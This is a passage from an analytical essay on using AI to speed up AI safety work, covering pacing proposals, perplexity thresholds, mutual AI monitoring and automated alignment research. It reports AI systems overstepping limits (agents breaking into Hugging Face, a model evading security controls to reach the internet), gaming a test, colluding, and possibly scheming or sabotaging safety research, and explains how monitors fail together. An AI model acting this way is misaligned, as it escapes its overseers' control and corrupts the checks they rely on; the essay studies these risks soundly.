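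The same arithmetic applies to capabilities research, where researchers can judge much of the work by whether a test score rises. The copies could bring close to the full elevenfold gain there, compared with fivefold in safety research. Automation would then speed up both but leave safety further behind. The labour argument therefore depends less on how many copies a developer can run than on how easily someone can check their output.

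### Carlsmith's race between two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the situation as a race between two levels of AI capability. The capability frontier is the most capable system a developer has built, and the limit of the safety range is the most capable system the developer can handle safely. The developer risks catastrophe when the frontier passes that limit.

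A feedback loop can drive each level. The capabilities loop is recursive self-improvement. In the safety loop, developers do safety work with AI that they can already use safely, which lets them safely use more capable AI for the same work. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to restrain it. AI labour could help with both, because his definition of safety work includes alignment research, measuring how dangerous a system is, and helping people to hold back when they need to. Restraint has a drawback in this picture, since a developer that stops building better AI also stops improving the AI that does its safety research.

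A commenter on the essay objected that every developer has its own frontier and safety range, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith had acknowledged this complication and left it out for simplicity. It matters for the investment question because a developer whose safety loop works well gains little if a rival's does not, unless it shares its methods and the rival uses them.

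Carlsmith's sequel, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People could work out how to build one by themselves, or they could first build AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts and continue with its help. Aligning an expert-level system should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, so the second route is open whenever the first is, and may be open even when the first is not. The argument is sound about which routes are possible, but it leaves out how dangerous they are. The second route takes developers close to systems that could escape control, whereas people without such help could in principle spend decades working on weaker models, provided that everyone waited.

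Carlsmith sorts the work by how well people can judge it. Experiments on how models behave resemble ordinary science, where people have a good record of telling sound results from unsound ones. Conceptual work, such as deciding whether an argument about future systems is valid, is harder to judge because people test it mainly by thinking about it, and they often disagree. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work. He also qualifies the point that people can judge AI proposals if they can judge one another's. People usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to do the job properly, but they may not have good reason to believe this of an AI system.

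That difference underlies two of the three objections that Carlsmith considers most fundamental. The first is that people may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, and the second is that power-seeking AI systems may secretly sabotage safety research while doing honest work on capabilities. The third is that any AI capable and empowered enough to help substantially might also be able to overpower humanity. Carlsmith cites Connor Leahy and colleagues, who argue that relying on AI for alignment gets the order wrong, because developers would need alignment before they could safely use the AI that is supposed to deliver it. He reports that, as of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further and wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment at all.

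Carlsmith accepts that these objections may turn out to be right, but he thinks giving up AI labour in advance would be foolish on present evidence, mainly because he doubts the world can sustain a long pause. Someone more optimistic about a pause could accept most of his framework and reach a different conclusion.

### Forecasts, bargains and inspections

AI could also reduce the danger without doing any alignment research. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes applications that would help people see a threat coming and agree on what to do about it. A forecasting system with a long public record of accurate predictions could give rival governments a shared view of how soon a dangerous capability will arrive. An automated negotiator could search thousands of possible agreements and take each side's secrets into account without revealing them to the other. An AI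 arms inspector could confirm that a data centre is complying with a treaty and report nothing else it found there.

Limits on AI development often fail because the parties don't trust each other. Two governments may both prefer to slow down and still race, because neither can verify that the other has slowed. If AI makes verification easy, AI-based countermeasures make a limit easier to agree on. Using these tools also requires less trust in the AI than automating alignment research does, at least for forecasting, where anyone can compare predictions with what happened.

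The weak point is adoption, because a government has to believe the forecast, act on it, and let the inspector in. Each side would also want to know who trained the inspector and whether the other side has tampered with it, so trusting a rival partly becomes a matter of trusting a model. Forethought also warns that better coordination could help a small clique take power, and that tools for making threats credible could encourage extortion.

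When AI capabilities change quickly, a few months can determine whether a protective tool, such as one for computer security or for detecting new diseases, arrives before the danger it addresses. Developers and charities can speed up a particular application by collecting training data for it, building tests that score it, or persuading a company to give it computing time. Forethought estimates that this may save only weeks or months for products the market already wants, but many months or even years for others. A group can usually speed up an application by itself, whereas delaying a dangerous one tends to require wide agreement.

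### AI systems that check one another

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argued while he was Meta's chief AI scientist that well-behaved AI systems would stop badly behaved ones, much as police stop criminals. The novelist and scientist David Brin made a related proposal in a 2023 essay for WIRED. Societies restrain powerful people by setting them against each other, as when one side's lawyer exposes the tricks of the other's. Brin would do the same with AI systems by giving each a registered identity that it can lose and rewarding those that report the misdeeds of others. Systems of equal ability would then have the means and the motive to catch a superhuman system that misbehaved, so people would not need to understand it themselves.

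The protection depends on the systems failing independently. If each monitor misses one attack in five, three that fail independently will all miss the same attack only 0.8% of the time. Three copies of one model with the same blind spot will all miss it 20% of the time, no better than a single monitor. The few frontier developers train on similar data with similar methods, so the rate for real monitors is probably somewhere between these two figures.

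AI systems might also find cooperating with each other more rewarding than informing on each other. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together. The incident does not refute Brin, because the agents lacked the incentive he proposes for reporting one another, but it does show that AI systems do not automatically become rivals. His comparison with lawyers also assumes a court that neither side can overpower. If AI systems were far stronger than people, the winner of a contest between them might have no reason to answer to anyone. Mutual checking works best while no system or coalition is much stronger than the rest, so a developer that gets far ahead of its rivals undermines it.

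### A guard without goals

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building an AI system that has no motives of its own. Their Scientist AI would explain and predict the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would weigh those theories to answer questions. Its answers would be probabilities, so they would reflect uncertainty when several theories fit equally well. Ordinary models learn to imitate people or to please them. The proposal is designed to remove both influences, because a system that learns to please people can also learn to deceive them.

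Such a system could guard against an ordinary AI agent, meaning one that pursues goals through its own actions. Before each action, the system would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system to speed up science and, eventually, to study whether anyone can build superintelligent agents safely. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

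The proposal fits Aguirre's account of the danger because it keeps generality and intelligence but gives up autonomy. One practical difficulty is that a threshold that looks strict may still allow frequent harm. If agents take a million actions a day and the guard permits any action with up to a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, the agents could cause an average of up to one serious harm a day. A stricter guard would make agents less useful, which would tempt developers to loosen it. The guard must also be able to predict the consequences of a very capable agent's actions, which may require it to be nearly as capable as the agent.

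Someone could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. The safety of a Scientist AI therefore depends on who controls it as well as on its design. Developing one requires investment in advanced AI, possibly a lot, but the proposal gives no reason to fund the goal-directed agents that take up so much of the industry's effort, so a limit on investment in agents would not affect it.

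### Whether safety research needs frontier models

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) argued that a pause would damage alignment research. Nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so engineers build something, see how it misbehaves and correct it. A ban on training models more capable than GPT-4 would limit researchers to testing their ideas on models that, in her view, developers could already align fairly well. She pointed to the years before 2020, when the field had no general-purpose models to study and relied on theory and toy experiments. Much of that work turned out to be irrelevant to the systems developers later built, and she thought some of it was misleading. She expected a pause to bring back similar conditions, in which researchers would come to accept plausible errors because no experiment could expose them.

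Critics disputed Belrose's account of the early theorists and her forecast for research during a pause. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander (2023) reports Daniel Filan's objection that the early theorists got some things right and even anticipated the direction of later research. Commenters on *AI pause will likely backfire* pointed out that researchers would still have existing models during a pause, and one guessed that GPT-4 alone could supply hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of experimental work. Another noted that a pause would also hold back capabilities, so slower safety research would have nothing to keep up with. Belrose replied that she expected research to get considerably worse, but not to return to pure theory.

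*We're not ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) also argued that researchers could learn a huge amount from the models of the time, and that it was hard to rule out catastrophic risks from models only modestly larger. Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, he would pause all investment in general improvements to AI capabilities. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. That interest makes his support for a pause somewhat more persuasive.

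Events since 2023 support part of Belrose's argument. Researchers confined to GPT-4 could not have studied a failure like the break-in at Hugging Face, although under a pause the break-in would not have happened. Once a model has shown a new kind of failure, researchers can study it in that model for a long time without training a stronger one. Safety researchers' need for frontier models is therefore a good reason to give them access to the best existing models, but a weaker reason to build stronger ones before they have finished studying those.

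How much weaker the argument becomes depends on what the next model would reveal. Belrose is optimistic about alignment and thinks that almost all the catastrophic risk comes from sudden jumps in capability, so she considers a steady supply of slightly stronger models the safe course. But if one of those models might be the first that people cannot correct, the most informative experiment could also leave them unable to run another.

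### From needing advanced AI to paying for more of it

If some problems can only be solved with advanced AI, whether to keep investing in capabilities depends on whether AI can make a decisive difference to safety before it can overpower humanity. Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" for the stage at which AI is capable enough to transform safety work but cannot yet disempower people, given the precautions in place.

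If existing models have already reached the sweet spot, the argument supports paying to run them on safety problems, but not making them more capable yet. If they haven't, some further investment in capabilities is necessary, but only until AI reaches it. If AI becomes dangerous before it becomes decisively helpful, further investment in capabilities will bring the danger before the remedy. OpenAI admitted in its 2022 alignment plan, as reproduced on the blog dmm, that even the least capable model useful to alignment researchers could be unsafe unless developers had aligned it first.

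Carlsmith expects that an AI able to take control from people could also do expert alignment research, so someone will probably have a capable enough research assistant for at least some time before people lose control. This is a reason for optimism, but only about whether the ability will arrive in time. Developers would still have to get honest work out of the AI and have enough time left to use the results.

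The pace of investment affects how much time passes between the arrival of helpful AI and dangerous AI. Suppose that AI becomes decisively helpful when it can complete tasks that take a person a month, and dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a year. These thresholds are invented, and real danger will not track task length so neatly. If task length kept doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, developers would go from the first threshold to the second in about 13 months. If each doubling took twice as long, they would take about 26 months. More investment brings helpful systems sooner, but it also shortens the period in which people can use them safely.

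The claim that someone will build the dangerous systems anyway changes this calculation, though less than its supporters suggest. If rivals will reach the dangerous level on a fixed date whatever a careful developer does, that developer loses nothing by getting useful AI earlier and using it for safety work. But the developer's progress also spurs its rivals and shows them which methods work, so the date is not fixed. The claim also makes spending on the protective uses of AI more urgent, since little time would remain, and many of those uses need data, methods of checking and computing time more than they need a stronger model. However, a tool that speeds up alignment research will usually speed up other AI research too, unless its owner gives up those other uses and keeps it for safety work.

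## Positions that combine restraint with AI-based safety work

A developer that uses its best model only for safety work combines restraint with reliance on advanced AI. Someone can deny that limiting investment is the only credible response, accept that some remedies need capable AI, and still want capabilities to advance more slowly. The plans that Anthropic and OpenAI published in autumn 2026 mostly combine the two approaches.

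### Differential development

Bostrom set out the principle behind such plans in 2002, before either company existed, and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that people should slow the technologies that raise the risk of extinction and speed up those that protect against it. He called this differential technological development. It aims to change the order in which technologies arrive, rather than delay them all.

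Suppose a dangerous AI system is four years away and the method that would make it safe is six years away, leaving people exposed for two years. If all research ran at half speed, the system would arrive in eight years and the method in twelve, leaving people exposed for four. If researchers instead moved from building the system to developing the method, the system might take five and a half years and the method five. No one would be exposed, although the system would arrive two and a half years earlier than under the general slowdown. The example leaves out one advantage of slowing all research, which is more time for legislators and the public to prepare.

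The principle is harder to apply when the protective technology depends on the dangerous one, which Bostrom calls a technology coupling. If alignment research needs capable models, slowing their development also slows the research. A combined scheme therefore has to restrict some uses of a capable model and allow others, and the schemes of 2026 differ mainly in which uses they allow.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

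*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) calls for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying alignment in them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to study, and he thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

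This partly answers Belrose's objection that a pause would leave researchers with nothing useful to test.

Amodei proposed three steps, with model training continuing throughout. Frontier developers would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a worldwide agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon did the same, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

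In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes five principles for a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, government agencies or licensed firms would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The fourth principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Under the fifth, an agency would set capability thresholds and block models that cross them without matching gains in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but suggests no values for the thresholds.

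The speed limit is the most specific of the five. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep the loop from speeding up out of control and give people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

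Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to at least January, to protect the model's weights (the internal numbers a thief would need) and improve its alignment. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Diario TI reports that more than 100 others will follow, including leaders of capabilities work. This is a clear case of differential development, because it moves people from capabilities work to safety work.

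### How much time a wait would gain

A 90-day wait can delay the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers can keep building it with help from the previous one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect using a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast. He generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In his median estimate, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait maintained throughout would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Delaying pretraining once by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he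 thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide, and the results depend on his group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research. But if the results are even roughly right, the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose would gain less than six months, not the one or two years he hopes for. The agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably, or the capability thresholds would have to provide the remaining time.

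The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's plan slows AI developers too little. In an earlier post, he compared the developers to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver ought to stop, but Amodei's plan was like slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises the 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would add up to a delay of 84 days, and only if capabilities research stopped during every wait.

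How much a waiting period achieves also depends on what is driving progress. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research, which a waiting period restricts. OpenAI, by contrast, attributes its acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If that is true across the industry, a limit on investment would restrict the larger cause of acceleration, but a waiting period would not.

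### OpenAI's pauses and thresholds

OpenAI had by then stopped some of its training twice. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September it paused training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Both pauses were reactions to trouble. A company that stops only after an incident depends on the incident being small enough to recover from, whereas a threshold agreed in advance would require it to stop before anything had gone wrong.

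On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed defining such thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 and the correct token after that a probability of 1/8, the geometric average (the square root of their product) is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this average, so it is 4, which means that on average the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

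OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which would be about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Free Press Journal reports the company's figures on its main test set. The middle column below converts them, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
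| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further abilities, not yet known |

Nobody could predict which ability would appear at which score, and Pachocki admits that OpenAI may not be testing for the next abilities. He therefore proposes that developers commit to not passing a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the 0.68-to-0.70 range is an extrapolation, not his proposed limit.

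The first test would concern monitorability, meaning how well people or tools can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. Developers now rely heavily on software that reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a successor to these monitors as his example of a sufficient advance. He expects AI to help with such work, but doubts it will help fast enough to match a surge in pretraining, which he thinks could come as soon as 2027. In Carlsmith's terms, he expects the safety loop to fall behind the capabilities loop unless somebody restrains capabilities development.

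On 30 November OpenAI turned the idea into policy. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also asks for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Progress past each threshold would require proof of sufficient safeguards. The limit relative to people is more unusual because it would apply even to perfectly aligned AI. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, OpenAI reasons that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. OpenAI would let the limit rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The limit would rule out, at least for a time, any remedy that only a system beyond human understanding could supply.

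The measure has serious defects, several of which Pachocki lists himself. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from reasoning, so a ceiling just below GPT-4's score would have permitted most of what OpenAI achieved up to late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly again only since GPT-5.3.

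Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total surprise of 80 units, but one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 80. The first model scores 0.80 per token and the second 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but companies would still need a common test set that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI's figures come from its own private code. Microsoft's AI chief has said the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

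Even so, a perplexity limit captures gains in pretraining efficiency, whereas a cap on training compute weakens every year as methods improve. The safety milestone is less well defined. Pachocki has not specified what it is, how to measure it or who would verify it, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters. A vague condition for lifting the limit, however precise the limit itself, lets the company under the most commercial pressure argue that it has met the condition.

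### Spending a lead

A developer that is ahead can exercise some restraint without waiting for any agreement. If it leads its nearest rival by four months, it can stop improving its models for up to four months without falling behind, and use its researchers, chips and best model for safety work in the meantime. The length of tasks that models can finish has recently doubled every 3.6 months, so the leader's model can finish tasks about twice as long as the rival's can, which also makes it the best model for assisting with research. A company far behind the leaders has neither the spare time nor the best model. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in his 2024 essay *The Checklist* that Anthropic's ability to do safety work depended in large part on its access to frontier technology.

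Developers have little time to spare. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is a large part of a few months' lead, but no company has the one- or two-year lead that he wants. A developer can also use its lead only once. If it slows down now, it will have no lead left when its models are more dangerous, but a rival may catch up if it waits, and nobody knows at what point models become dangerous.

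Using up a lead is also different from giving up sales. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. But a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to develop the next one. The relevant test for safety is whether capabilities research slows, and by that test Lifland's figure of two or three days for the pretraining delay is small.

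In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz describes the view of the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in which people would use AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned systems would stay far enough ahead to keep misaligned ones from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. This plan relies heavily on AI-based countermeasures, but it also needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one.

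### A fixed share for safety

In the 2023 paper *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That share would grow with the budget, so new investment would fund safety as well as capabilities. OpenAI, by contrast, promised its Superalignment team a fixed amount of computing power.

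Anthropic spent an estimated $5.93 billion or more on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A third of that is almost $2 billion, about six times what Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. A company that moved a third of its budget to safety, having spent nothing on it before, would cut its capabilities spending by a third. But if the budget then grew by 85% a year, as the big cloud companies' capital expenditure has, capabilities spending would return to its old level in about eight months. A fixed share for safety therefore mainly speeds up protection, and anyone who thinks capabilities must also slow down needs a second measure.

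A share also gives companies a reason to relabel existing work, and the label is harder to verify than the amount.

### Safety research that also raises capabilities

Relabelling is possible because safety and capabilities research overlap. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Leike, developed a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, partly to make it pursue what people want. OpenAI later used the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which set off the investment boom that now worries many of the same researchers.

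In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) combined the scores of many language models on general tests into a single capability score for each model, then checked how closely results on safety tests followed it. More capable models did better on many of the safety tests, including those of truthfulness and moral judgement. A company could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher safety scores as the result of safety research. Other safety tests did not show this pattern, and on tests of knowledge useful for weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. The researchers recommended that safety research aim at properties that do not improve merely because capabilities do.

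The condition that OpenAI proposed two years later largely meets this standard. Pachocki expects existing methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models advance, partly because models increasingly notice when they are being tested or trained. A developer cannot count on scale alone to make its models easier to monitor, so it would have to do separate work to meet the condition.

A safety method can be worth developing even if it also advances capabilities. If a project brings a safety technique forward by six months and dangerous systems forward by one, it gains five months, and companies are quicker to adopt a technique that improves their products. But this overlap makes an exemption for safety work hard to police. Suppose Anthropic spends the first 14 days after training a model on finding out why models cheat on their tasks. The results would make the next model safer and probably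 also improve its training data from the fifteenth day on. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety, and that outsiders cannot check the delay in pretraining because they never saw the original date.

Embedded evaluators are the obvious way to check compliance with the 14-day rule, because someone with an employee's access could see what the new model is doing. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but reports that the laboratories have not granted the full access they promised, since they also want to protect their trade secrets. Until they do, outsiders have to trust Anthropic to follow the rule.

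### Objections from both directions

Advocates of a pause think these schemes accept the wrong goal. Lifland doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race. Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Amodei's stated reasons for not pausing combine a worry that authoritarian states would build AGI first with a belief that developers can build AI safely, and a universal pause would remove only the worry. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that developers could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation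 of how it would discover that it was wrong.

Opponents of slowing down point to rivals. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often does not know whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. In this way, a voluntary limit can shift customers and their money to the least careful developer.

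Amodei replies that good practices spread. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice led them to choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. This is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing risk reports, but less so for giving up months of progress. He also concedes that leading the field, which makes Anthropic's example influential, accelerates everyone. Both companies accept that voluntary action is not enough and ask for shared rules.

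Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objects to the shared rules in Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure because Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but doesn't address how to align the officials who could block it. Le Pogam also expects the established laboratories to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei's proposed exemption for smaller companies would protect them only until they reached the frontier.

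Any wait also delays benefits, which Amodei feels personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. How much is lost depends on what the wait restricts. Under the 60-to-90-day rule, a hospital could use a new model from the first day, and patients would lose only the benefits that its successors would have brought sooner. Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models, which will last until the company is better at detecting misuse, immediately denies users the benefits of those models.

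## Can AI systems do safety research before they become dangerous?

Carlsmith's sweet spot is the range of capability in which AI can advance alignment beyond what people would achieve alone and developers can still safely rely on it. Whether AI can help with alignment in time depends on whether it becomes this useful before it becomes unsafe to rely on, and on how long the time between the two lasts. Relying on AI becomes unsafe when a misaligned system could do too much harm or when nobody could tell whether its results were sound. A model can be excellent at running experiments and poor at interpreting the results, so both thresholds may differ between kinds of research.

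### The bootstrapping objection

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will become dangerous before it can work out how to align a superintelligence. People have not solved that problem, so a system that did would have to understand minds like its own better than people do. Its developers would have to know that it was aligned before they could rely on its solution, an objection that Leahy and colleagues also raise. Weaker systems could safely do smaller jobs, such as tracing what goes on inside a model, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that these would add up to a solution.

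Supporters of automation hope to avoid this circularity by bootstrapping. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises this plan. Developers start with an agent they have confirmed is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They use it to gather evidence on whether its slightly more capable successor is scheming. If the evidence is good enough, the successor helps to assess the next model, and so on up to superintelligence. Every assessment has to be right, and if each had an independent 95% chance of being right, ten in a row would all be right only about 60% of the time.

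The main reply to the objection, which Leike gave when he proposed automating alignment research, is that checking research is easier than producing it. For example, anyone with a computer can confirm that two large numbers multiply to give a third, even if finding them took years and the person who found them is untrustworthy. If alignment research could be checked in the same way, developers could use results from a system they did not trust.

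Researchers can check some of an AI system's safety research without trusting the system. Suppose a system proposes new training data to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions when a user disguises the request as role play. Researchers train the chatbot on the data, send it disguised requests that the system has never seen, and count the failures. The count does not depend on the system's honesty. A dishonest system could still choose data that also instils some other behaviour, which this count would not reveal, so researchers need many different tests. But they can improve the tests without trusting the system.

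Suppose the system produces an argument that a model trained to be honest while people can catch its lies will stay honest once they can't. Experiments on weaker models can only test whether a model is honest while people can catch its lies. To test whether it stays honest afterward, developers would have to build a model whose lies nobody can catch and put it where it could do harm, but they needed the argument to decide whether that was safe. People therefore have to judge the argument by reading it.

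Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, expect AI to make mistakes in safety research that are harder to find than human ones. Training AI on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. The remaining errors may look nothing like those reviewers know from human colleagues, and reviewers would have far more work to check. Human scientists also misjudge arguments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe may deploy it before they discover their mistake.

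Individually sound results can also mislead when taken together. Suppose a developer initially thinks a new model is as likely to be scheming as not, then collects ten studies that each favour "not scheming" by two to one. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming multiply to 1,024 to one, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on one shared assumption about how models work, they may provide little more evidence than a single study, which would leave the chance at about 33%. Studies by copies of the same model are especially likely to share assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing method of overseeing AI handles this problem well.

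The reply therefore answers the objection for research whose results can be scored by experiment. It is a much weaker answer for the decision to build the next model, which depends on someone's judgement about whether the tests measure what the model would do in use.

### Research that an experiment can score

OpenAI's Superalignment team studied one such problem in the 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Collin Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on a weak model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system, and measured how much of the performance gap the strong model recovered. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong one gets 90% when trained on correct answers, a strong model that gets 80% right after training on the weak model's answers has recovered two thirds of the gap. Strong models often did much better than their weak supervisors,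 though usually not as well as when they were trained on correct answers.

In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents work on a problem that people had already researched, and reported that the agents outperformed the human researchers. Anthropic concluded that automated research was already practical for problems where a test can grade the results. The agents also gamed the test in ways nobody had anticipated, and the company now sees designing good tests as the main bottleneck. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent, which reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help.

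A broader study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce in other models:

- giving in to a user's false belief
- complying with a disguised harmful request
- obeying instructions hidden in a document
- seeking power that a task does not call for
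- lying under pressure
- making claims that a source does not support
- letting a person's demographic group shape an answer
- revealing private information
- exploiting loopholes in a goal
- hiding uncertainty

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests whose questions the agents never saw. Each test score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. The program combined these scores using a geometric mean. With two tests, closing 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other gives a combined score of 40%. Closing none of the gap on one test gives a combined score of zero, so the agents had to improve on every test.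 The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not been told about. The methods chosen for follow-up still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and, with few exceptions, in simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. When agents had only one test to improve on, their gains did not carry over to other tests, so the quality of the result depended on people supplying several good tests.

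Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had published on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher cost $150.

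The setup gives the agents an advantage, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The people submitted their ideas without seeing the scores, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, many of which built on earlier ones. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the highest would be about eight points too high. Luck on that scale could not explain a 65-point difference on deception, but learning from failed attempts might explain much of it.

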